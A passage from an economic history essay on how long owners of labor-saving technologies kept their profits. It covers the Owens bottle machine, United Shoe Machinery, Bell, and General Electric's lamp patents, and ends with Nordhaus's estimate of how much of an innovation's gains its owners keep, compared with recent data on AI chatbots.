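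The union did not try to stop the machine. It accepted a 20% wage cut in 1909 on the bottles the machine made best, and another 20% in 1912, but these cuts saved very few jobs, because cutting a labor cost of $1.47 by 20% still leaves about $1.18, against 10 cents with the machine. The union also persuaded employers to take fewer apprentices, though later than it should have, and to divide work among more men. It welcomed semi-automatic machines because they needed a skilled operator. In 1909 it taxed working members 6% of their pay to support the unemployed. An unemployed married man got $7 a week, about what he used to earn in a day.

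The blowers' union also made little effort to win the jobs on the Owens machine, because there were too few of them and they paid badly. In 1906 an attendant earned 20 cents an hour, less than a quarter of a blower's pay. The mule spinners were in a better position, because each self-acting mule still needed a minder with some experience and authority over the assistants. The gap in pay was smaller with the gob feeder, and the blowers' union secured jobs for some of the men the feeder displaced.

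Stern concluded that the Owens machine would have displaced the older methods at once if its owners had not restricted its use. The monopoly therefore slowed both the blowers' losses and the fall in bottle prices. Rising demand also helped the blowers. Bottle output nearly doubled between 1904 and 1919, and until 1907 the union had more work than its members could do.

The boys also lost their jobs, one of the machine's clear benefits. In 1899 some 7,000 children under 16 worked making bottles and other pressed and blown glass, often beside furnaces where the air reached well over 100°F. By 1919 the whole glass industry employed about 1,400 children. The National Child Labor Committee said in 1913 that the machine had done more to end child labor than the committee's own campaign for laws, according to ASME's *Owens AR Bottle Machine*.

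Workers who stayed in the industry gained little from its rising productivity. A bottle worker produced 4.4 times as much in 1925 as in 1899. Yet average yearly earnings across the glass industry, adjusted for the cost of living, were about 5% lower in 1925 than in 1899, even though thousands of poorly paid children pulled down the 1899 average. Stern's earnings figures cover all glassworkers, not just bottle workers, but they make a large gain for bottle workers unlikely.

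### United Shoe Machinery's leases

The United Shoe Machinery Company was the most durable of these owners, and it did not depend on any one patent. It was formed in February 1899 by a merger of the main American makers of shoe machines. Their machines sewed soles and did "lasting", the job of pulling the leather upper tight over a foot-shaped form. A good hand laster finished about 50 pairs a day, and the early lasting machines did several times as many.

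United leased its important machines and would not sell them. Gordon McKay, whose sole-sewing company joined the merger, had collected a few cents on every pair of shoes since the 1860s, and United also charged by the pair. Its advertisements in the 1910s put the average royalty on all its machines at less than three cents a pair. Early leases ran for 17 years. According to the 1918 Supreme Court case published by Justia, they required the shoe factory to use each machine to full capacity and barred it from using some machines on shoes that had passed through a competitor's. If the factory broke one lease, United could take back every machine. The Supreme Court allowed the merger and the leases in 1918, but in 1922 it struck down the clauses that shut out competitors' machines.

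The remaining leases still protected United. The full-capacity clause required a factory with a United lasting machine on a ten-year lease to keep that machine busy before using a competitor's. If the factory returned the machine early, it owed an extra charge. United's fee also covered repairs, so a factory that switched saved nothing on repairs for its other machines, and a competitor had to build a repair service before it could sell much. Since United did not sell its complicated machines, few second-hand ones reached the market.

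Around 1947, nearly fifty years after the merger, United supplied about 85% of the demand for shoe machinery (excluding ordinary sewing machines), the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts found in *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corp* (1953). It had 99% of the side lasting machines in use and 97% of the machines for welt sewing, which joins the upper to the sole. It was weakest in attaching soles with cement, a newer process in which it had only 40% of the machines and competed with a company called Compo.

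The judge, Charles Wyzanski, did not think United had behaved immorally, and he credited part of its success to good machines and service. But he ruled that its leases had kept competitors out. He ordered United to offer its machines for sale as well as for lease, shorten the leases, charge separately for repairs, and license its patents for a reasonable royalty. He refused to break up the company. The government thought competition was growing too slowly and went back to court. A 1969 judgment published by the U.S. Department of Justice required United to give up enough business to reduce its market share to 33% at most. Its dominance had lasted about seventy years, four times the length of an American patent at the time.

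Blair and Boylston Herndon (2004), in *United Shoe Machinery Revisited*, argue that United's practices mostly helped competition. They have a point about shoe manufacturing, where anyone could lease the machines and a small firm could start up with little capital. In 1947 there were 1,462 shoe manufacturers, competing hard on price and style. United charged them on equal terms, so any saving left after its fee could pass through to shoppers. Owens's exclusive licences, by contrast, gave a few bottle makers an advantage that the rest could not buy. United's profits also look modest for a near-monopolist, at between 9% and 13% a year on its assets before tax in the late 1940s. But these facts don't show what a competitor would have charged, and United took higher profits on some machines than on others.

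Shoe workers had fought over the machines long before the merger. The Knights of St. Crispin, a union founded in 1867, grew to about 50,000 members, who swore not to teach newcomers the trade. The union lost a series of strikes and collapsed in the 1870s. Later unions mostly accepted the machines and bargained over piece rates. Lasters and stitchers lost their craft, but output grew from 217 million pairs in 1899 to 485 million in 1947, and the census count of shoe workers rose from about 140,000 in 1899 to about 210,000 in 1919. Demand for shoes grew enough to keep total employment rising, whereas demand for bottles did not grow enough to keep the blowers employed.

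### Did British workers share in the industrial revolution?

These trades were small parts of their economies. Most economists look to early industrial Britain for the effect of many machines arriving over several decades. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen compared output per worker with real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living). Between 1800 and 1840, output per worker rose by 37% while real wages hardly moved, and the rate of profit doubled. After 1840 wages caught up. Allen named the lag after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s.

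Allen argues that wages lagged behind productivity because capital was scarce. New machines made investment very profitable, but workers were too poor to save much, so the money had to come from the profits and rents of property owners. Labor was a poor substitute for machines and buildings, so employers with too little capital could not use many more workers. High profits gradually paid for more investment, and by the middle of the nineteenth century there was enough capital for wages to rise along with productivity.

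The first criticism concerns the wage series. Allen built on the work of Charles Feinstein, who found that workers' real incomes rose by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark found much faster growth using building workers' wages and a different price index. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf object that most series multiply a daily wage by a fixed number of working days. They collected data on the pay of men hired by the year and concluded that people worked more days over time. If so, yearly incomes grew faster than daily wages, and part of the rise in output per worker came from more days of work instead of better machines. Both corrections would narrow the gap Allen found between growth in output per worker and growth in wages.

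In a 2022 paper, Nicholas Crafts accepted that wages lagged but disputed what the lag means. Workers spent most of their pay on food, which became more expensive relative to the cloth and other goods they made. Measured against the prices of British output, wages roughly kept up with productivity, and labor's share of national income changed little. On this view, workers lost out because food was expensive and productivity grew slowly, rather than because capital owners took a much larger share. Crafts's argument about shares seems to me the stronger one, but a stable share did not help workers who could not afford bread.

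Patents can't explain much of the lag on either account. Allen's model has no monopolists in it, so it would produce the same lag if everyone could copy every machine for free. Many people could. Arkwright's patents were gone by 1785, Crompton's mule never had one, and Watt's expired in 1800, just as the worst decades for wages began. Other pressures were at work as well:

- The population of England and Wales doubled between 1801 and 1851.
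- War with France until 1815 raised taxes and food prices, and the Corn Laws then taxed imported grain until 1846.
- Trade unions were illegal from 1799 to 1824.
- Britain exported more than half of its cotton cloth for much of the period, so foreign shoppers got much of the benefit of cheap spinning.

### One trade at a time

Each of the four machines replaced labor in one trade, and none was a general purpose technology. That trade's wages limited what the owner could charge. American bottle blowers earned perhaps $16 million in total in 1905 (9,000 men at $7 a day for about 250 days), and even a perfect monopolist could not have collected more than that by replacing them. An owner whose machine worked in hundreds of trades could draw on the wages of all of them.

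The harm to workers was limited because blowers who lost their jobs could become laborers, packers or machine attendants at wages that the Owens bottle machine had not affected. American union pay rates rose by about 27% between 1907 and 1917 and by about 80% more by 1924, while the remaining hand blowers earned $7 a day in 1924, the same as in 1907. Many displaced men still did badly, because they owned a house in a glass town or had family there, and because their next job paid far less.

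## Why did control of the telephone and electric light outlast the first patents?

The telephone and the electric light reached far more customers than any bottle or shoe machine, yet their first patents earned rents only briefly. Bell's first patents protected the telephone for about 14 years, and Edison's company enforced its main lamp patent for about three. But Bell ran most American telephones until the 1980s, and General Electric, which took over Edison's patent, still led the lamp business in 1947.

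| Source of control | What it protected | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Bell's patents of 1876 and 1877 | Telephones of every design | 1880 to 1894, about 14 years |
| Bell's long-distance lines and refusals to connect | Calls between towns | 1894 to about 1921, 27 years |
| Regulated telephone monopoly | Local and long-distance service | 1921 to 1984, 63 years |
| Edison's lamp patent | Carbon filaments in sealed glass bulbs | 1891 to 1894, about 3 years |
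| Agreements among lamp makers | The price of carbon lamps | 1896 to 1911, 15 years |
| Patents on tungsten and gas-filled lamps | More efficient lamps | 1912 to 1933, 21 years |
| Licences resting on lesser lamp patents | Shares of the lamp market | 1933 to 1945, 12 years |

### The Bell patents

Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876 and an improved instrument in 1877. In 1878 Western Union, the national telegraph company, entered the telephone business in competition with the Boston investors who owned Bell's patents. It used instruments by Thomas Edison and Elisha Gray and already had poles and wires in every state. Bell's company had about 3,000 telephones around Boston, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Patent Scope, Not Invention, Decided the American Telephone Market*.

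The Bell company sued Western Union, and the two firms settled in November 1879, before any court had ruled. Western Union sold Bell its exchanges in 55 cities, gave up its telephone patents and promised to stay out of the telephone business for 17 years. In return, Bell stayed out of telegraphy and paid Western Union 20% of its telephone rental income. *Telephomania* (2014), an essay on early telephone companies, treats the deal as a division of the market. The deal removed Bell's only competitor with a national network, which Bell's patents, still untested in court, might not have done.

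Bell licensed local firms to run the exchanges, where operators connected the calls. Mueller (1997) reports in *Universal Service* that these firms had to rent their telephones from Bell for $14 a year each, although a telephone cost about $4 to make. Western Union received 20% of the rent and Bell kept $11.20, so Bell recovered the manufacturing cost in a little over four months. At $11.20 each, the roughly 237,000 telephones Bell had in service at the start of 1894 would have brought in about $2.7 million a year.

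The rental made up a quarter to a half of the subscription price in small and medium-sized exchanges. Much of the rest paid for real costs, which rose as an exchange grew. One manager estimated he would have to raise rates by $5 for every 100 new subscribers. Customers expected a bigger exchange to be cheaper, and they blamed the monopoly when it wasn't.

Many people tried to get around the patents. In 1884 two promoters opened an exchange in Utica, New York, and charged less than half Bell's rates. They had 300 subscribers by October, and Bell shut them down with a lawsuit. An Indiana farmer bought telephones from Canada to connect his house with a tenant's, and Bell's agents confiscated them, though Bell had no line near him.

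By its own count, Bell's company went to court 600 times and won. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld its patents by four votes to three in *The Telephone Cases*, decided on 19 March 1888. If one justice in the majority had voted the other way, the patent monopoly would have ended about five years early.

### The independents

Bell had concentrated on business customers in cities. In 1884 it had exchanges in only 52 of the more than 7,000 American towns with under 10,000 people. After its basic patents expired in March 1893 and January 1894, local investors and farmers set up thousands of independent companies. According to the free-market site Mises Wire, Bell still owned Emile Berliner's 1891 patent on a transmitter, the part of the telephone that a caller speaks into. The independents' growth suggests that this patent did little to protect Bell from competition.

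The United States had 266,000 telephones in January 1894, and Bell ran 89% of them. By January 1908 the country had 6.1 million, and Bell ran half, according to Purple Motes' *early U.S. telephone competition*. Bell's revenue per telephone fell by about half after inflation, but it ran about 13 times as many telephones, so its total revenue must have grown roughly sixfold. Its margin on each telephone was thinner than the $14 rental had given it.

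AT&T, by then the parent of the Bell companies, denied that competition had lowered prices. Its 1909 annual report compared cities where Bell had a rival with cities where it had none, and revenue per telephone had fallen about equally in both. AT&T attributed the fall to lower operating costs. The comparison is weak because AT&T did not name the cities, and because the threat of a rival gave Bell a reason to cut prices even where it had none. The comparison also left out the many places that had no telephones until an independent company arrived. Still, some of the fall in revenue per telephone came from lower use, since subscribers made about 25% fewer local calls per telephone in 1907 than in 1893.

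### Refusing to connect

A telephone is worth more when it can reach more people. Bell's general manager, Theodore Vail, had planned for this while the patents still protected the company. His contracts gave each local Bell firm an exclusive territory but reserved the long-distance lines for the parent company. If a local firm broke away after the patents expired, its customers would be unable to call the next town. Economists call such lines a complementary asset, something scarce that a technology needs to be useful.

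Bell also used the lines against the independents. In 1894 the manager of an independent exchange in Mt. Sterling, Kentucky, offered to build a line to the nearest Bell exchange so that his customers could call Lexington. Bell routinely refused such offers. The courts allowed this, holding that a telephone company had to serve the public fairly but did not have to serve its competitors.

Many independents also came to oppose connecting with Bell, hoping to replace it. By 1907 many cities had two telephone systems whose customers could not call each other. In Portland, Oregon, some 7,000 customers paid for both in 1913. One hotel there had the independent company's telephones in its 400 rooms, so guests had to use a telephone in the lobby or a hallway to call Bell customers.

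Mueller argues that refusals to connect made competition stronger. If the Mt. Sterling exchange had been connected to Bell, it would have had no reason to build its own line to Lexington, and the two companies would have cooperated. Instead, both sides rushed to sign up towns and households. That rush explains much of the growth in telephones before 1907, but the lack of connection left the independents with weaker long-distance service. By 1910 their connected lines ran from New York to Kansas, yet they could not carry a conversation more than about 300 miles.

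### How Bell regained control

Vail, who had left in 1887, returned in 1907 as president of AT&T. He saw that more than half of the independents' telephones were in places where Bell had no exchange, so Bell would not lose local customers by connecting them. In October 1907 he let those independents join the Bell network while keeping their own equipment. The number of independent telephones connected to Bell rose from about 297,000 at the start of that year to 1.2 million two years later. Each added telephone made Bell's service more useful and reduced the reach of the independents' rival network.

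Bell also attacked the independents' long-distance business. An AT&T manager calculated that halving Bell's rates would ruin a rival's profits on busy routes while barely reducing Bell's, and Bell cut its rates in parts of Ohio. In the larger cities, it tried to buy out its competitors. Many were willing to sell because their costs had risen as they grew, but agreements with city governments often fixed their rates.

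By 1913 AT&T faced antitrust suits, and the Postmaster General wanted the government to take over long-distance lines. On 19 December AT&T's vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, promised the Attorney General in a letter that the company would sell its stake in Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies, and open its long-distance lines to the independents. AT&T had bought the stake, about 30%, in 1909, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*.

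The third promise did little for independent telephone companies. It applied only to exchanges more than fifty miles apart, and 95% of calls went a shorter distance. An independent had to build a line to the nearest Bell exchange and pay ten cents a call on top of the normal charge. Its customers could then call Bell's customers, but Bell's customers could not call them. Mueller found no evidence that any sizable independent took up the offer.

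The ban on takeovers stopped many mergers, but only for a few years. The Attorney General reinterpreted it in 1914 to allow some local mergers. According to *Monopoly Asserted*, from History of Computer Communications, AT&T could buy a competitor from 1917 if it sold an equal number of telephones to other independents. Congress removed the restrictions in the Willis-Graham Act of 1921, which Sterling, Bernt and Weiss treat as the end of local competition.

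Historians disagree about how much of this was AT&T's doing. A century later, the FCC, the American communications regulator, described the 1913 letter as an important milestone in AT&T's strategy to dominate the market. Mueller calls it a brief pause. He points out that large independents were still in business after 1913, that the government had the legal power to block the mergers, and that voters and city councils usually supported the mergers because they wanted a single system. The votes are good evidence that people disliked having two systems, but Bell had helped create that problem by refusing to connect with independents, and merging was one of the few remedies available.

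After 1921, state and later federal regulators supervised Bell's rates, so it could not charge as much as an unregulated monopolist would have. The monopoly lasted until the government broke up AT&T in 1984, even though a 1956 court order had required the company to license its patents.

### Edison's late victory

Edison's patent of January 1880 covered a carbon filament in an all-glass bulb with the air pumped out. The filament was as thin as a thread and had high electrical resistance, so it drew little current. A power station could therefore supply many lamps on one network, each working independently.

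The Edison company did little to enforce its lamp patent for five years. In 1883 its directors thought that their few competitors were not worth the cost of a lawsuit. The company still made about three quarters of American filament lamps when it sued in 1885. It won at trial in July 1891 and on appeal in October 1892. By then General Electric, formed that April when Edison's company merged with its chief rival, was making only 40% of the country's lamps (Bright, 1949, *The Electric-Lamp Industry*).

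General Electric refused to license Edison's lamp patent to its competitors and won court orders that closed several of their factories. Westinghouse, which had a contract to light the 1893 Chicago World's Fair, switched to an older design that closed the bulb with a stopper. This lamp lost its vacuum sooner but did not infringe the patent, and it sold for 30 cents when the usual price was 50. The patent was due to run until January 1897, but American law at the time ended a patent early if an older foreign patent on the same invention expired, and Edison's Canadian patent expired in November 1894.

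| Year | List price of a standard lamp | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1886 | $1.00 | Edison's lawsuit under way |
| 1891 | 50 cents | Trial court upholds the patent |
| 1892 | 44 cents | Appeals court agrees |
| 1893 | 50 cents | General Electric closes rival factories |
| 1894 | 25 cents | Patent expires in November |
| 1896 | 12 to 18 cents, then about 20 | Lamp makers agree on prices in August |

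The court victory raised the price of a lamp by only about six cents for a year. Bright says that Edison lamps temporarily regained about three quarters of the market, but Katznelson and Howells argue in *Inventing-around Edison's incandescent lamp patent* that General Electric's share was stable or even shrinking. *Light Bulb* puts the company's share at about half throughout the 1890s.

The prices support the view that the patent gave General Electric little power, although the financial panic of 1893 also pushed them down. Katznelson and Howells add that lamp patent applications surged after the rulings, as inventors looked for designs that Edison's patent did not cover. General Electric came close to bankruptcy in these years. The Edison company and its successors spent about $2 million on more than 200 lamp and lighting suits between 1885 and 1901.

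### Fixing the price of a lamp anyone could make

General Electric made lamps more profitable by reaching agreements with its competitors. In March 1896 it agreed with Westinghouse to share patents, except those on lamps, for fifteen years. In August it formed an association with six other lamp makers that fixed prices and divided customers among its members. Ten more firms soon joined, and Westinghouse agreed to charge the same prices. The price of a lamp rose to about 20 cents, though the basic patent had expired almost two years earlier.

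General Electric then secretly bought control of many of these competitors. It owned 75% of the National Electric Lamp Company, which bought small lamp makers and presented itself as an independent rival. In 1910 General Electric made 42% of American lamps, National 38% and Westinghouse 13%. These three firms charged about 17 cents for a standard carbon lamp, while some independents charged 11. Americans made about 55 million carbon lamps in 1909, so an extra 6 cents on 93% of them would have come to about $3 million a year. Some of the price difference may reflect better quality.

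Price agreements often fail because a member undercuts the others or a newcomer does. Several things kept this one together:

- Dealers who wanted the newer, more efficient lamps, on which General Electric held patents, had to buy all their carbon lamps from the group as well.
- The main makers of glass bulbs gave General Electric prices as good as or better than those its competitors paid.
- The two main outside suppliers of lamp-making machinery would sell machines covered by General Electric's patents only to firms it approved.
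- Power companies preferred suppliers that could provide a whole installation, from generators to lamps, and only General Electric and Westinghouse could.

Customers also had little reason to shop around for a lamp that was a few cents cheaper, since most of the cost of electric lighting was the electricity.

The federal government sued in 1911. The court banned the price agreements and ordered General Electric to dissolve National. General Electric complied by absorbing National, which raised the share of lamps sold under General Electric's own name to 80%.

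### New filaments and new licences

The 1911 order still allowed a patent owner to set prices in its licences, and General Electric soon gained a much stronger patent. Two Austrian schoolteachers, Alexander Just and Franz Hanaman, had developed a tungsten filament that used far less electricity than a carbon one. General Electric acquired the American rights, and the patent was granted in February 1912. The company also owned two later improvements by its own scientists, William Coolidge's flexible tungsten wire and Irving Langmuir's gas-filled bulb.

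Many small firms made tungsten lamps without permission, and General Electric's share of the market for large lamps fell to 64% by 1914. The courts upheld the patent in 1916. This time General Electric offered licences to firms that had made tungsten lamps in 1915, perhaps because its attempt to shut down every competitor in the 1890s had damaged its reputation.

General Electric's lamp licences limited how much each firm could grow. Under its 1912 licence, Westinghouse paid General Electric a 2% royalty on sales up to 15% of the two companies' combined total, and 10% on anything above that. From 1927 the higher rate was 30%, which left Westinghouse little reason to compete for more customers. Westinghouse also had to follow General Electric's prices. The smaller licensees could set their own, but most had tiny quotas, and only 11 of 32 were still in business by 1927.

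General Electric also controlled the retail price of its lamps. The 1911 order forbade it to fix dealers' resale prices, so it stopped selling lamps to dealers and made them its agents, keeping ownership of the lamps until a customer bought them.

The government sued again in 1924 and lost in the Supreme Court in November 1926. Chief Justice William Taft reasoned that a patent owner could refuse to let anyone else make the lamp, so it could also let a competitor make it on condition that the competitor charged a certain price, as long as the condition was a reasonable way of earning the patent's reward. He also accepted that the dealers were real agents.

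In 1927 General Electric had 65% of the lamp market by value, Westinghouse 18% and the other licensees 12%. The main tungsten patent expired in 1929, and the gas-filled patent in 1933. Imports of large tungsten lamps jumped from under 1 million in 1929 to nearly 12 million in 1930, at an average value of about 3 cents each. General Electric kept its licensing system going until 1945 with lesser patents, such as one on bulbs frosted on the inside. By then it had restrained competition in lamps for nearly half a century after Edison's patent expired.

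### Why electric power was different

Electric motors and generators came from the same two dominant firms, General Electric and Westinghouse, which had more than 75% of the business in electrical goods outside communications by 1896. Their patent pool credited General Electric with 62.5% of the value of the combined patents and Westinghouse with 37.5%. Each paid royalties only if its share of sales exceeded its share of the patent value, so it was costly for either to take business from the other.

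Yet their profits were not enormous. In 1910 General Electric earned about 10% on its assets, and Westinghouse earned about 6% in the year to March 1911. Those figures include the profits from lamps.

Much of the gain from electric power went to factories that rearranged their floors around it. Once each machine had its own motor, a factory could also move into a cheaper single-storey building and stop one machine without stopping the rest. No supplier owned these ideas, and any manufacturer could copy them.

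Watt could charge a third of the value of the coal his engine saved because a committee could estimate how much an older engine would have burned. The savings from a new factory layout were harder to measure. Motors also lasted for years, while a lamp burned out after about 1,000 hours and the customer had to buy another.

Timing also hurt the owners, because the main patents expired before most factories relied on electric motors. Westinghouse paid $1 million, plus $1 per horsepower, for Nikola Tesla's alternating current patents, the most important of which dated from 1888 and expired in 1905. The economic historian Paul David estimated in 1990 that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach half. He credited electrification with about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the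 1920s, fifteen years or more after Tesla's main patents expired.

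## How much of the gain do innovators usually keep, and what wears it away?

Nordhaus (2004) estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* that American innovators outside farming keep, on average, about 7% of the gains from a new technology at first and about 2.2% over its whole life. Customers get nearly all the rest through lower prices. Bell, General Electric and United Shoe Machinery are famous partly because they kept their positions for decades, which is unusual.

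### From one price to the whole economy

Nordhaus starts with a single innovation that makes something cheaper to produce. The price falls, but not all the way to the new cost:

new price = new cost + appropriability ratio × (old cost − new cost)

The machine that does a $60,000 job for $6,000 saves $54,000 a year. At an appropriability ratio of 7%, its owner charges $9,780 and keeps $3,780 of that saving, while the firms that use the machine and their customers get the other $50,220.

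The owner's share then shrinks as patents expire, competitors copy the invention or design around it, and better products appear. Nordhaus combines these into one rent decay rate. At 20% a year, the share after *t* years is the initial share times e^(−0.2*t*), so it halves about every three and a half years.

| Years after introduction | Owner's share of the saving | Price of the machine | Owner's yearly rent |
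|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | $9,780 | $3,780 |
| 5 | 2.6% | $7,390 | $1,390 |
| 10 | 0.9% | $6,510 | $510 |
| 20 | 0.1% | $6,070 | $70 |

Nobody can observe the saving from every American innovation, so Nordhaus worked out what the formula implies for total profits. Each year, new innovations bring their owners new rents, while the rents on older ones wear away. If productivity grows at a steady rate *h*, the two effects balance, and the extra profit settles at a fixed percentage of costs:

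extra profit margin = *a* × *h* / (*d* − *h*)

Here *a* is the appropriability ratio and *d* is the decay rate. With *a* at 7% and *d* at 20%, the extra margin is about 0.4% of costs when productivity grows 1% a year and about 0.8% when it grows 2%. Profits should be slightly higher when productivity grows faster, and the size of the difference can be used to estimate *a*.

Nordhaus looked for this difference in official data for 1948 to 2001. He compared total factor productivity growth with property owners' income as a percentage of total costs. In the simplest version, that percentage was about 0.4 points higher in a year when productivity grew one percentage point faster. Across eight versions, some using annual data and some using ten-year averages, his estimates of the initial share ranged from 5.9% to 10.4%, and he chose 7% as his central figure.

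A cost saving keeps benefiting people after the innovator's rents have gone, so the innovator's share of the total gain over time is much lower than its initial share. Nordhaus assumed 3% annual economic growth and a 10% discount rate, and concluded that innovators keep 2.2% of the total, with a range from 1.3% to 3.3%. Those inputs actually give about 1.8% if the initial share is 7%, and 2.2% if it is 8.3%, the average of his eight estimates. He may have used that average.

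Nordhaus used the estimate to judge the dot-com boom. If firms in computers, software and communications could keep 90% of the gains from their sudden burst of productivity for a long time, their stock market value should have risen by about $5.8 trillion, which is close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If they could keep only 7%, it should have risen by about $410 billion. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005) added estimates for major industries and reached the same conclusion about the boom.

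### How far to trust the 2%

Nordhaus assumed the 20% decay rate because it fits the rate at which patent owners stop renewing their patents. When he tried to estimate the rate from his own data, he got negative numbers, which would mean that rents grow with age. He attributed this to the business cycle, because productivity and profits both rise in booms.

The assumption strongly affects the initial share but has much less effect on the lifetime share. The first two columns below come from Nordhaus's results, and the third is calculated from them using his growth and discount rates.

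| Assumed decay rate | Average initial share | Share over the innovation's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| 20% a year | 8.3% | 2.2% |
| 30% a year | 12.9% | 2.4% |
| 40% a year | 17.4% | 2.6% |

The data give a fairly good estimate of total rent in the economy, but they don't clearly separate the size of innovators' initial share from how quickly it fades, because a large share that fades quickly produces about the same total as a small share that fades slowly. The 2.2% estimate is therefore more reliable than the 7%.

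The estimate counts only rents, so it leaves out the normal return on research and understates how much customers pay innovators.

The 2.2% averages over all productivity growth, including improvements that nobody owns, which is a bigger problem for this topic. Nordhaus gives the example of better weather forecasts, which help many businesses but earn the forecasters no rents. Economy-wide data also don't show rents that one firm takes from another, because the average margin doesn't change if an inventor's profit comes entirely out of a competitor's.

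The owners of strong patents did much better than the average. Watt's contracts entitled him to a third of the coal savings, and Owens at first took about 60% of the labor savings on milk bottles. Under Nordhaus's other assumptions, an owner whose share of the gain starts at a third and decays at 20% a year keeps about 9% over the life of the invention, or about 19% if the share decays at only 5% a year. So the 2.2% average is a poor guide to what a rare, well-protected monopoly would keep.

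### Later estimates

*Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (Okumura, 2026) cites two estimates of the annual return on an extra dollar of research. Bloom and colleagues (2013) estimated 20.7% for the firm and 55% for society, while Lucking and colleagues (2019) estimated 13.6% and 57.7%. The firm's return is therefore about 38% of society's in the first study and 24% in the second. Both shares are far above 2.2%, mainly because the firm's return includes the normal return.

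Okumura thinks the older method overstates what firms earn. When an innovator takes customers from a rival, the method counts the full value of the rival's lost sales as the innovator's gain, although the innovator has to pay workers and suppliers to produce those goods. Okumura corrects for this and finds that society's return is 6.24 times the firm's, so the firm's return is about 16% of society's. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) also supports a large gap, finding that the benefits of innovation are many times its cost, even on conservative assumptions.

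Studies of single products give a wide range of shares:

- For HIV/AIDS drugs introduced from the late 1980s, Philipson and Jena (2005), in *Who Benefits from New Medical Technologies?*, estimated that innovators kept 5% of the gains.
- For statins, which lower cholesterol, Grabowski, Lakdawalla and Goldman (2012) estimated that consumers kept 76% of the value of the longer lives the drugs gave people who started them between 1987 and 2008. That leaves at most 24% for the drug makers.
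- For cotton that makes its own insecticide, Traxler and Falck-Zepeda (1999), in *The Distribution of Benefits from the Introduction of Transgenic Cotton Varieties*, estimated that Monsanto, which owned the gene, kept 21% of the gains in 1996 and 35% in 1997.

Monsanto was nearly a monopolist, but cotton farmers still received an estimated 42% of the gains in 1997. A farmer won't buy the new seed unless it is more profitable than the old one. Monsanto also charged almost the same price everywhere, so farmers with the worst pests paid much less than the seed was worth to them. Traxler and Falck-Zepeda warned that the split could change if the company found ways to charge different farmers different prices.

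Monsanto's share depended heavily on the product, even within one year. Falck Zepeda (2000) estimated that in 1997 the company kept 7% of the gains from soybeans that tolerate weedkiller, much less than its share for cotton. The total gains from the soybeans were more than five times as large, however, so Monsanto earned about as much from them ($74 million) as from cotton ($67 million).

In *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked 1,908 American users of AI chatbots in March 2026 whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The average user wanted about $124, which comes to $172 billion a year across 115 million users. The chatbot companies' worldwide consumer revenue in 2025 was about $14.2 billion, or 8% of the two figures combined. An update by Nguyen, also titled *What is generative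 AI worth?*, puts the value to American users at $183 billion in July 2026.

These answers are hypothetical, and a minority of heavy users account for most of the total. The median user wanted only about $11. The revenue figure comes from a July 2025 forecast and leaves out sales to businesses, where the savings on labor would mostly appear. The survey also asked about losing every AI tool at once. No single developer can threaten that today, but a sole owner could, so competition currently stops developers from charging for part of the $172 billion.

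### Are rents wearing away faster?

There is some evidence that competitors now arrive sooner than they did in Edison's time. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001), a study of 46 major new products, found that the first competitors took almost 33 years on average to enter the market around 1900, but only 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

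AI models lose market share even faster. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. A leading model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks and fell 96% in a year, and newer models from other companies took about four fifths of the lost share. A model developer's position lasts longer than any one model's because the developer can release a better model. Even so, a leading developer's advantage over the other top developers shrank by about 39% to 50% a year, more than twice as fast as the decay Nordhaus assumed.

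These rates don't translate directly into rents, because they measure shares of revenue and leads in capability, while Nordhaus's rate applies to the share of a saving that the innovator keeps. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily. Its market was growing about twelvefold a year, so a typical leading model still on sale after a year earned about as much as it had at the start.

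### The historical cases side by side

The table lists the machines and networks from the earlier sections. "Years of rents" means the years in which the owner had effective control, though some owners earned only modest profits in that time.

| Technology | General purpose? | Replaced labor? | One owner? | Years of rents | What ended them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watt's engine | Yes | Mostly saved coal | Yes | About 10 | Struggling customers, rival builders, then expiry |
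| Arkwright's cotton machines | No | Yes | Yes | At most 16 | Expiry and a court defeat |
| Roberts's self-acting mule | No | Partly | Yes | None | Competition from the older hand mule |
| Owens bottle machine | No | Yes | Yes | About 13 | A rival design |
| Owens and Hartford's pooled patents | No | Yes | No, two | About 20 | Antitrust |
| United Shoe's machines | No | Yes | Nearly | About 70 | Antitrust |
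| Bell's telephone patents | Arguably | Mostly not | Yes | 14 | Expiry, then entry |
| Bell's regulated network | Arguably | Mostly not | Nearly | 63 | Antitrust |
| Edison's lamp patent | No | No | No, rivals kept selling | 3 | Expiry |
| General Electric's lamp agreements and later patents | No | No | No, a group it led | About 49 | Loss of the main patents, then of the licensing system |
| Electric motors and generators | Yes | Mostly not | No, two | No large rents | Main patents expired before most factories had motors |

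In no past case did a single owner control a general purpose technology that replaced labor. Watt's engine comes closest, but it mostly saved coal while he controlled it, and steam spread through most of the economy only after his patent expired. The machines that replaced workers each served one trade. Electric motors went into factories of every kind, but two firms sold most of them, and the motors mainly replaced steam engines and belts.

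Control that rested on an owner's original patents alone lasted 16 years at most. Four owners who had other ways to keep control held it for between 20 and 70 years. Bell had a network that customers needed to reach each other. United had leases and a repair service that made switching expensive. General Electric and the bottle machine owners made agreements with their competitors and kept acquiring patents.

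The economist Mordecai Kurz argues that this is how technology monopolies normally develop. As Janeway (2024) summarizes the theory, an innovation brings monopoly profits, which the owner invests in protecting and extending its power. Kurz's main example is General Electric, which he says held market power for a century from the 1890s. The theory also fits Bell and United.

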